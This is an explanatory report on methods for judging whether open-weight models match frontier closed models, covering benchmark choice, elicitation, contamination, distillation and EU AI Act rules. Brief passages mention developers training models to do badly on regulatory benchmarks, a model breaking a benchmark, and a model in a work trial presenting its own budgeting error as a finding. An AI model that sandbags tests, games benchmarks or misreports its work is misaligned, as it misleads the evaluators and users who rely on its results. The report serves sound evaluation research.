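# Testing whether an open-weight AI model matches the frontier: benchmarks, contamination and elicitation

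## What it means for an open-weight model to match the frontier

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service or a licensed host. Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026, is closed. The frontier consists of the most capable models available at a given date. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the top performer on its hacking tests has consistently been a closed model.

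The basic tool is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, built one from 60 photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. Scores on it rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. To run a benchmark, testers need a harness, a program that gives the model tasks and tools, runs it in a loop and collects its answers. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) suggest a harness for programming tests with a command line, a Python interpreter and a file editor. Without the editor, the same model would probably fix fewer bugs.

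Contamination, which is exposure to the test tasks or their answers, can make a model's score too high. If a developer's training data include a web page with the answer key to a public maths benchmark, the model may recall answers that it was supposed to work out. Weak elicitation can make a score too low. Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by trying those tasks a few more times. If they had counted each refusal as a failure, they would have mistaken unwillingness for a lack of skill.

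### Who asks, and what depends on the answer

Governments want to know whether an open-weight model matches the frontier because its release can't be undone. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, block a user, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but these options are lost once other people have copies of the weights. AISI therefore treats the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight equivalent as time to prepare. Defenders with access to the closed model can use that time to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get the same capabilities without the safeguards.

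An experiment that Epoch AI reported in October 2026 suggests what becomes possible when that time runs out. The source code of a browser's security fix can become public before the update reaches users, and it shows where the flaw is. GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2, turned such fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits that need only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 per release.

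Companies want to know whether an open-weight model matches the frontier because they can run it on their own machines, send no data to its developer, and rely on it not to change or disappear. It may also be much cheaper. On the hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost per task at $15.17 for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2, at the developers' advertised prices. Regulators, especially in the European Union, want to know because a developer's legal duties can depend on how its model compares with others.

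### Three forms of the claim

A company that now pays for Opus 4.6 wants to know whether GLM-5.2 matches it. "GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6" is a claim about a named reference model. Testers check it by running both models on the same tasks under the same conditions, and they decide beforehand the largest difference they will count as a match (the equivalence margin). If the claim was true in June, it is still true in December, even if Opus 4.6 is far behind the frontier by then.

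A fixed task threshold is more useful to a network defender than a comparison with another model. The test is whether the model can finish a particular attack without help. Once an open-weight model passes, that capability remains available permanently because nobody can recall the copies.

Policymakers tend to measure the gap between open-weight and closed models in months. This lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. To calculate it, evaluators need a series of closed models with known release dates. They find the first one that did as well as the open-weight model and subtract its release date from the open-weight model's.

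AISI's results for GLM-5.2 show how one of these claims can be true while another is false. AISI gave the model two types of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to problems for specialists with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could read and write up to 2.5 million tokens (units of text) per attempt. The second was a group of cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that the model must break into step by step. The range that AISI describes in detail, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten attempts at it, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

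GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks, at every level of difficulty, but not on the range. There, its average run kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled before finishing the attack. That was still enough to match Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. The lag is four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the range. AISI gives the range result less weight because it rests on few ranges and because a stall may come from either a missing hacking skill or a failure to keep following a long plan.

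A model can also pass a worrying threshold while trailing the frontier. GLM-5.3 wrote the Firefox exploits in the same month that Epoch AI placed it six to seven months behind the closed frontier in hacking. Those exploits matter to someone with an out-of-date browser regardless of the lag.

Converting a lag in months into a difference in ability requires knowing how fast the frontier was moving. A four-month lag equals eight points on a test if closed models gain two points a month, but forty if they gain ten. This matters now because in April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its figure of four to seven months for the lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps.

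### Which ability, and which frontier

All three claims also depend on what counts as being able to do a task, since a model may solve it once in many attempts or every time. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt, independently of the others, then in *k* attempts it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and every time with probability *p*^*k*. If one model has *p* = 0.8 and another has *p* = 0.5, their chances of succeeding at least once in five attempts are more than 99.9% and 97%, while their chances of succeeding all five times are 33% and 3%. An evaluator who reports only one of these measures can therefore make the weaker model look nearly equal to the stronger one or far behind it.

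Whether to measure a model's best attempt or its reliability depends on the use. An attacker can usually tell at once whether an exploit works and can keep trying, so the best attempt matters most to defenders. Cheap models increase the risk because they allow more attempts. AISI estimates that, at advertised prices, a full 100-million-token run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so about seventy V4-Pro runs cost as much as one Opus run. But repetition helps only if *p*, the chance of success on each attempt, is above zero. V4-Pro got less far on "The Last Ones" than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and not at the frontier in hacking even at its release. If every run stalls at the same step, seventy runs get no further than one. A company that wants software to process invoices overnight unattended should look at reliability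 instead.

Matching the frontier can also mean matching it overall or in a single domain. Hobbhahn and colleagues argue for a single overall number because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the earlier research they build on, three underlying components account for 97% of the variation in scores. They take the first component to be general ability, and in their worked example they compute it as a weighted sum of four benchmark scores, each written as a fraction of one, minus a constant of 5.25. The weights are 3.27 for GPQA-diamond (hard science questions), 2.60 for MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), 2.30 for MATH-level-5 (mathematics) and 1.98 for HumanEval (short programming tasks). In such a sum, a high score on one benchmark can make up for a low score on another. A model that scores ten points below its reference on GPQA-diamond loses 0.327, and it makes up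 the loss by scoring about 12.6 points above the reference on MMLU-Pro.

That is reasonable for a general ranking, but not for a question about weapons or hacking. Hobbhahn and colleagues themselves caution that programming benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological capabilities. AISI's study covers only hacking, and AISI rules out inferences to anything else. The choice of what to measure changes the published estimates. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the overall lag at four months, well short of its later figure for hacking.

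All these comparisons are with models that outsiders can use. Laboratories also hold stronger models that they have not released, because they train, test and often work with a model before offering it to anyone. An open-weight model is therefore at least as far behind the best model in existence as it is behind the best released one. Defenders outside the laboratories can prepare only with the systems they have access to, so the time they have to prepare should be counted from a frontier model's release. But comparing only released models could be badly misleading when judging which company or country leads in AI.

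### High-impact capabilities in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on the developer of a general-purpose model (roughly, one that can do a wide range of tasks) that matches the frontier. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, part of the Act's official online text, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that "match or exceed" the capabilities recorded for "the most advanced" general-purpose models. The Act classifies a model with such capabilities as one "with systemic risk", and its developer, which the Act calls the provider, must assess and reduce the large-scale dangers that the model presents.

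The EU AI Act compares a model with a reference model that it does not name. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* lists "indicators and benchmarks" among the tools for deciding whether a model has high-impact capabilities. It does not specify any benchmarks, even in the consolidated text that followed the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary steps of arithmetic). This threshold measures training computation, and the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes it as only one of the relevant approximations for capability. The recital adds that the full range of a model's abilities may become clearer only after release.

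In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission (2025) explains that it expects the level that counts as "the most advanced" to move as capabilities grow. A developer whose model exceeds the computing threshold can argue that the model falls short of the frontier, but the developer bears the burden of evidence. Benchmark results form part of that evidence. They may be forecasts, because the duty to notify the Commission can arise before training ends, when there is no finished model to test.

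Here a developer gains by showing that its model does *not* match the frontier, whereas in an advertisement it would claim the opposite. Hobbhahn and colleagues therefore discuss developers who train a model to do badly on the chosen benchmarks or test it half-heartedly. They rely partly on reputation to deter this, since customers also see the low scores. This gives some protection, but a company with few European customers might not mind.

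Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how many models make up "the most advanced", how close a score must be to "match", whether the comparison is overall or by domain, or whether average or best attempts count. The Commission refers to models "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a group with a lower cutoff, and an open-weight model four months behind might well be above it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave the cutoff to the enforcing authority. Their worked example uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the reference, and they mention the later o1 and Claude Sonnet 4 as alternatives. The same open-weight model could have high-impact capabilities when compared with GPT-4o and lack them when compared with a later model. Hobbhahn and colleagues also recommend reviewing the benchmarks and thresholds every six months, after which some models might drop out of the class.

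The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a laboratory uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market, so an experimental model does not count towards the legal frontier. However, in its guidelines the European Commission also treats a model as placed on the market when a company uses it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others. A model that no customer uses, but that writes most of the code for a company's product, could arguably belong to the legal frontier. The Commission has had powers to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, although developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

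### Similarly safe or safer models in the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary rulebook for demonstrating compliance with the EU AI Act. Under its Safety and Security chapter, a developer faces lighter requirements if it shows that its model is no more dangerous than a "safe reference model", one that has already been through the full risk assessment or was on the market before the chapter appeared. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a company that trains Claude's three sizes, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, at once and wants its safety demonstration for Opus to cover the other two.

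To count as "similarly safe or safer" with regard to a given risk, a model has to meet three conditions:

- The developer foresees no materially different way in which the risk could come about.
- On none of the relevant "light-weight benchmarks" does the model score higher than the reference model, give or take a "negligible margin of error".
- No known difference in design, capabilities or safeguards could be expected to increase the risk materially.

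If a model qualifies on one risk, the developer may skip testing by independent evaluators for that risk and need not give them free access to the model. If the model qualifies on every risk the developer has identified, the developer also doesn't have to update the model's safety report every six months.

The model must score at or below the reference on every benchmark, so a higher score on one cannot be offset by a lower score on another, as it could be in a weighted sum. The model that made up for weak science with 12.6 extra points of general knowledge would fail, unless its developer could show that the extra points add no material risk. The chapter does not name the benchmarks or specify how many a developer must run. It requires strong elicitation in model evaluations generally, but does not specify whether the reference model's old scores are acceptable or testers must run it again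 with the newer techniques.

The two phrases about error are harder to apply, because neither specifies a number and they can support opposite conclusions. One lets a developer overlook a "negligible margin of error", while the other requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for uncertainty, including errors of measurement. Suppose a new model scores 71% on a hundred questions and the reference model scores 70%. Each score has a standard error of four to five points, so the difference could easily be due to chance, and a developer might dismiss it as negligible. A cautious regulator could reply that, with so much noise, the new model should score several points below the reference before anyone calls it similarly safe.

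This route is even harder for an open-weight developer to use. The developer must know the reference model thoroughly. The chapter assumes this for the developer's own models, but for anyone else's it requires all the information that a full risk assessment would need, including the parameters. A rival's closed model will therefore rarely qualify. GLM-5.2 equals Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, but Z.ai could not claim the status on that basis. Even if Z.ai had full access to Opus 4.6, the last of the three conditions would still be an obstacle, because Anthropic can monitor and ban users of Opus 4.6 and nobody can do the same for every downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. The chapter lists a model's release strategy among the possible sources of risk, so models with equal scores can pose different risks.

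The European Commission's chapter also uses open-weight models as the yardstick in one other place. Developers who sign the Code commit to protecting their models' parameters against theft, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. Each strong open-weight release thus raises the capability level below which closed models are exempt. The chapter does not define "inferior" by any benchmark, margin or domain, so one could argue either way about whether the exemption covers a closed model that beats every downloadable model at biology but loses to the best of them at everything else.

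## Choosing the benchmarks

The choice of benchmarks can change a model's estimated lag behind the frontier by half a year. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, closed models that were then about two months old. CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested V4 Pro in April 2026 on a suite it had fixed beforehand, and the model looked more like OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

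CAISI, a government body that evaluates AI models, used nine benchmarks from five domains. It compared V4 Pro's percentage scores with those of Opus 4.6, GPT-5.5 (the strongest of the four) and GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper OpenAI model.

| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | V4 Pro minus Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 32 | 46 | 32 (estimate) | −14 |
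| Software | SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 73 | 79 | 74 | −5 |
| Software | PortBench | 78 | 41 | 60 | 44 | −16 |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79 | 74 | 72 | 74 | +2 |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96 | 87 | 91 | 90 | −1 |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 | 79 | no score | 63 | 46 | −17 |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 90 | 92 | 97 | +5 |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 93 | 95 | 96 | +1 |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99 | 92 | 94 | 96 | +2 |

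V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within a point of it on GPQA-Diamond. Most of its deficit comes from three tests. CTF-Archive-Diamond has 285 difficult "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a program to reach hidden text. In PortBench, a model must rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles in which a model must work out a rule from a few examples.

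### The domains that the claim covers

A tester has to choose the domains first, because two models can rank differently in different domains. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra led by 166 to 164 on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics.

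CAISI's five domains suit a claim about general technical ability, but not one about drafting contracts or reading photographs, which none of the nine benchmarks tests. A single domain can also contain quite different skills. In software, V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by five points on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairing existing projects, and by sixteen on PortBench, which tests moving programs to new languages. A company that mostly fixes bugs could draw a different conclusion from these results than one that mostly ports old programs.

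### Difficulty and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when strong models score so near the maximum that it no longer separates them. The maths contests in CAISI's suite are nearly saturated. On PUMaC 2024, from a Princeton University competition, GPT-5.4 mini scored 93% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%, whereas on PortBench they scored 41% and 78%. If a budget model scores within three points of the best model on a test, a tie between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on that test is weak evidence that they are equally able.

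The same difference in ability produces a smaller gap in scores near the top of the scale than in the middle. Suppose all the tasks on a test are equally hard, and one model has twice another's odds of solving each. If the weaker model scores 50%, the stronger one scores 67%, a gap of 17 points. If the weaker model scores 95%, the stronger one scores 97.4%, a gap of only 2.4 points.

Differences between top scores can also come from very few questions. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 by 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME, a practice version of an American school contest. Each exam in that contest has 15 questions, so a question or two could account for the whole lead.

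A saturated test can hide a large gap between models. In an earlier evaluation, published in December 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On MMLU-Pro, the test of general knowledge, all seven models in the comparison scored between 85.5% and 90.2%, and K2 Thinking was half a percentage point behind GPT-5. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, K2 Thinking scored 40% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

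Benchmarks become less useful over time because developers target the tests they will be judged on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, therefore uses different benchmarks for each of three periods since 2022. For 2023 models it uses school maths problems and single-function programming tasks, and for 2026 models it uses long tasks in software engineering, web research and office work.

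Some newer tests leave models much room to improve. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports on 206 professional tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and materials science. The best model scored 12% when SemiAnalysis released GDPx at the start of November 2026. By the end of that month, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%.

A test this hard is poor at separating weaker models, though. No model from outside OpenAI and Anthropic scored above 10.9%, so two open-weight models could differ a good deal in ability and still finish only a few tasks apart. A test separates two models best when both solve around half of it, and V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 both come close to that on PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

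### Faulty test items

Models may score low on a benchmark because its answer key is wrong. Epoch AI audited FrontierMath, its benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and corrected errors in 42% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 4, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose after the corrections, but the models' rankings stayed broadly similar.

Errors that affect all models alike tend to lower scores and narrow the gaps between models without changing their ranking. If the answer key is wrong for one question in ten, a perfect model scores 90% and a true gap of ten points shrinks to nine. A comparison with a reference model is therefore still useful when a fair number of questions are bad. With a fixed threshold, the same errors can cause a model that deserves to pass to fail.

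Other faults help some models more than others. Gabor, in *Every Benchmark is Broken*, describes a benchmark built from problems on Codeforces, a programming contest site. The benchmark's public version lacked the site's own test cases, and the replacements let some incorrect programs pass, which favours a model that writes plausible but careless code. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford University's AI institute (HAI), warns that flawed items can promote weaker models and penalise better ones. A strong model may also find a fault itself. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that GPT-6 Astra discovered a way to break Epoch AI's board-game benchmark.

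Flawed questions do the most harm on a nearly saturated test, because once two models answer every sound question correctly, any difference in their scores comes from the flawed ones.

Finding bad items takes work that many benchmark builders may not have done. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, built a benchmark of questions that people find easy. In their final check, they threw out 115 of 251 groups of questions for ambiguity, wrong answers and similar faults. Epoch AI has started to publish reviews of benchmark quality. In the batch that Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, it verified one benchmark, judged three flawed and lacked the information to judge four.

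At least one benchmark in CAISI's suite, SWE-bench Verified, has known problems. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* cites an OpenAI post detailing significant issues with it. V4 Pro's small deficit on that benchmark is therefore weaker evidence that it is close to the frontier than it appears.

### Reference scores under the same conditions

The same essay criticizes comparisons between scores from tests run under fundamentally different conditions. In an example from The Decoder, an AI news site, one model's score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from 74% to 80% depending on the settings. That range is six times the gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 on the same benchmark.

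A tester should run both the open-weight model and the reference model, rather than copy the reference model's score from its developer's announcement. CAISI notes that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompt, harness and token budget. Comparing CAISI's 74% for V4 Pro with a higher score for Opus 4.6 from another source would therefore exaggerate the gap between the models.

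CAISI controlled the harness and token budgets across its comparison, but its results are incomplete. V4 Pro's 32% on CTF-Archive-Diamond is a statistical model's estimate based on a subset of the challenges. CAISI's table of scores also omits GPT-5, the model V4 Pro is supposed to equal.

A reader can fill in part of that column from the K2 Thinking evaluation, which shares four benchmarks with the later one (SWE-bench Verified, GPQA, OTIS-AIME and SMT). V4 Pro scored three to eleven points higher on all four in May 2026 than GPT-5 did in December 2025. Some of the difference may come from changes in CAISI's set-up. But if the two models are level overall, GPT-5 must have done better on other tests, and its scores under the May conditions would show which ones.

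### Fixing the suite before seeing results

Someone who picks benchmarks after seeing the scores can reach almost any conclusion, even if the tests are all sound and comparable. Using only true scores from CAISI's table, an advertiser could pick FrontierScience and the three maths contests and report that V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on all four. A rival could use the same table to report that V4 Pro trails by at least 14 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2.

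Pre-commitment, or fixing the suite before seeing any results, removes this freedom. CAISI says it pre-committed to its suite and "did not select benchmarks on the basis of results". DeepSeek was free to choose the benchmarks for its own report, but it couldn't run PortBench because CAISI hadn't published it, so the test's absence from that report is no sign of selective reporting. Cloutier and colleagues say they chose their benchmarks by "personal taste and popularity".

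Even a tester who commits to benchmarks in advance knows how earlier models did. Of the eight benchmarks in the K2 Thinking evaluation, CAISI kept four for V4 Pro, dropped four and added five. Dropping MMLU-Pro made sense, since it barely separated the models. But CAISI knew from the earlier results that K2 Thinking was furthest behind GPT-5 at hacking, and the new suite gives hacking a fifth of the total weight. A government has reason to test hacking regardless of those results, so the weighting isn't evidence of bad faith. A dated public list of benchmarks, with a reason for each change, would let outsiders judge the choices for themselves.

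### Objections to CAISI's suite

Nobody outside CAISI can properly inspect PortBench. CAISI plans to release a detailed description, but its evaluation of V4 Pro describes the test in only a few lines. Secrecy keeps the tasks out of training data, but it also hides any mistakes in them. Epoch AI keeps most FrontierMath problems secret too, and the audit shows how many errors such a collection can contain.

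Evaluators can withhold a benchmark's questions and still publish the method. For FrontierMath and four other benchmarks, Epoch AI publishes task definitions that are very close to the code it runs. Secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole gap between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6, because Opus 4.6 has a lead of similar size on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which draws on an existing hacking platform from Arizona State University. V4 Pro's score on that benchmark is only an estimate, however.

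A second objection is that CAISI may not be impartial, since it belongs to the US Department of Commerce and compares American models with Chinese ones. *China is falling behind in the AI race*, an article in The Decoder, says CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It contrasts the widening gap CAISI reports with an index from the company Artificial Analysis, on which the gap has stayed roughly constant. This criticism is more about the trend than about V4 Pro, and it doesn't identify any benchmark as unfair. CAISI's best answer to the suspicion is its statement about pre-commitment, but outsiders have to take that on trust.

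DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, to assess a later version of V4 Pro. Concordia AI placed the model's dangerous capabilities below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas it tested, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026). According to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings, and the fee did not depend on them. The result still gives only modest support to CAISI's finding that V4 Pro is behind the leading models, because a low score for dangerous capabilities makes a developer look safe and so suited DeepSeek.

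The strongest objection is that the gap comes from a few benchmarks. V4 Pro leads Opus 4.6 by an average of 0.7 points on the six benchmarks other than CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. CAISI's eight-month figure is based on an overall ability score that weights each domain equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning have one benchmark each. Applied to these nine benchmarks, that rule gives CTF-Archive-Diamond and ARC-AGI-2 a fifth of the weight each and PortBench a tenth, so the three make up half of the total. Each maths contest counts for a fifteenth.

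CAISI could reply that the gap shows up on those three tests because they are hard enough to reveal it. That plausibly explains the lack of a clear gap on the maths contests and GPQA-Diamond, but it works less well for FrontierScience, where even GPT-5.5 scored only 79% and V4 Pro finished two points ahead of Opus 4.6. The scores support a more specific conclusion than either party's headline: V4 Pro was about level with Opus 4.6 on science questions and well behind it at hacking, porting software and inferring abstract rules. The maths contests were too easy to tell the two apart.

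### Whether equal scores mean equal work

A company that wants to replace a closed model cares how well the new model does the company's own work, and benchmark scores may be a poor guide to that. Epoch AI tested this on tasks from its staff's work. In the first round, reported in October 2026, six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing a graphic, building an interactive data tool and drafting a short research article. Each model got a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee, and had one attempt without human help.

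In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that the best-performing models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, produced work that met 65% of the requirements Epoch AI would set for an employee. The researchers count this as failure, because any of these pieces would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a human had submitted it. In one task, Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do.

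Mantell and Stewart report that the open-weight models in the first round struggled even on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, on which the closed models did best. This finding covers the open-weight models as a group, so it doesn't show whether any one of them did worse at work than its benchmark scores would predict.

For the second round, reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) again tested six models. None met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of Epoch AI's benchmark index. An open-weight model that caught up with the leaders on that index would therefore still need to be tested on real work.

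The model with the higher benchmark score may not be the more useful one. Cloutier and colleagues say that Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K3 may score higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for daily work. They attribute this partly to the better products around Fable 5 and partly to how easily developers can train on close imitations of public benchmark tasks. One office's preference is weaker evidence than graded work, especially when the staff know which model they are using.

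Ordinary scores can hide how reliable a model is. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 prompts, in 136 groups of four close variants, and ran each prompt six times. Their strictest measure is the chance that a model answers all four variants in a group correctly four times each. To estimate it, they take every possible set of four runs from a prompt's six, find the share of sets with no wrong answers, and multiply the shares for the four variants. If a model answers a prompt correctly in five of six runs (83%), only 5 of the 15 possible sets have no wrong answers, so the prompt's share is 33%.

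The top five models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try but averaged 86% on the strict measure, which required them to be right in all six runs. Small differences between models also grew, with Claude Opus 5.5 trailing GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on the strict measure. The difference would have been larger if errors were spread evenly across prompts, but they tend to recur on the same ones. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from prompts it got right only some of the time.

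All 29 models that Kelly and colleagues tested are closed models from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic, so the results can't show whether open-weight models are less consistent. A comparison with open-weight models could be slightly unfair to the closed ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that at least one model in a panel of closed models had failed. A text-only model could attempt only 228 of the prompts, because the other 316 include an image.

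Consistency on easy questions doesn't guarantee good work either. GPT-6.2 Astra led on the strict measure with 92.4%, but scored only 19.3% on the professional tasks of GDPx and did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard. A company considering a switch to an open-weight model should include a sample of its own tasks in the suite, decide in advance what counts as acceptable work, and run each task several times with both models.

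## How test questions leak into training and how to detect it

When testers compare two models, contamination matters most if it raises one model's score more than the other's. Leaked answers can make an open-weight model appear to match a closed model that is better, or inflate the closed model's score and hide a real match.

### Copies in the training data

In pre-training, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. Benchmark builders often post their questions and answers online, so a developer who collects web pages can pick up a whole test by accident.

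*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) shows how complete these copies can be. It tested four open-weight base models, which have had only pre-training, on 20 benchmarks. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it answered. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, then wrote out other questions from the same test, in the published order and with the correct answers. In one programming task it also reproduced a misspelling, "examble".

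The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the full question, any options and the official answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval, 80% of GSM8K (school maths problems) and 35% of the main GPQA set in this way. GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI used to test DeepSeek V4 Pro, is a subset of that set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, from the same series as V4 Pro, reproduced 9% of HumanEval and none of GPQA. This makes V4 Pro's near tie with Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond a little more credible, although V4 Pro is a different model and its later training could have exposed it to the questions.

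Test questions can also enter the training data in other words. A forum user may restate a maths problem, or a website may publish it in Chinese. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) distinguishes exact copies from reworded ones and notes that translated copies are hard to catch by comparing wording. Exact and reworded copies both count as contamination, because either one gives the model the answer to a test question.

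Solutions can leak into training data even if the benchmark doesn't. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects, which publish their fixes and release notes. A developer who removes every copy of the benchmark from the training data but keeps the projects' code will still train the model on many of the answers.

### Training on another model's output

Developers often train one model (the student) on text generated by another (the teacher), a method called distillation. If the teacher was trained on a test, some of what it learned may reach the student, even if no test question appears in the student's training data.

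In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) tried this with small models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They trained the teachers on the main GPQA set and had them write either replies to ordinary instructions or plain sequences of numbers. They then trained students on this output and tested them on GPQA-Diamond. On average, students trained on the replies gained 4.8 points, and those trained on the numbers gained 3.2.

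Part of that gain did not come from the leak. For the smallest student, the researchers repeated the experiment with a clean teacher that had not trained on GPQA. The number sequences from the contaminated teacher raised the student's score by 3.5 points, and those from the clean teacher raised it by 2.0. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, so the difference is three questions, which could easily be chance. The ordinary replies are better evidence of a leak, because those from the contaminated teacher raised the score by five points (ten questions) and those from the clean teacher did not raise it at all.

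In a parallel experiment, the teachers trained on the practice questions of another benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and the students took its separate test questions. The students gained about three points from the teachers' ordinary replies. Mansurov and colleagues treat this as a transfer of knowledge about the task, since no teacher had trained on the test questions. The same training procedure can therefore pass on either contamination or a narrow skill, depending on what the teacher was trained on.

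An open-weight developer who trains on a closed model's output can't know which tests the closed model was trained on. If the developer asks the closed model to invent practice problems, that model may reproduce test questions it has memorized, and the developer would have no reason to suspect them. The size of this effect between unrelated models is unclear, because Mansurov and colleagues used teacher and student models from the same family. They cite earlier work in which traits passed from teacher to student through number sequences only when both models shared a base model. Ordinary text, such as worked solutions, is a more plausible route from a closed American model to an open-weight Chinese one.

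### Tuning against a public test

A developer can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its questions, for example by writing thousands of similar ones and training on those. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing". It is narrow specialization rather than contamination, because the model may become better at that kind of task. But a customer whose tasks differ benefits little.

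Repeatedly checking new versions of a model against a public test and keeping the best one has a similar effect, and some of the apparent gain is luck. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on 100 questions, and each version has a 70% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others. The best version will score about 78% on average, even though all 20 are equally able. Real versions of a model tend to make the same mistakes, so the gain from luck is usually smaller.

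The researchers also ran two models on MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 76% on the original tasks to 63% on the changed ones, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 84% to 68%. Both scores may have fallen partly because the changed tasks are harder. The gap narrowed from 8 points to 5.5, so tuning to the original tasks could explain some of Kimi's lead but not all of it.

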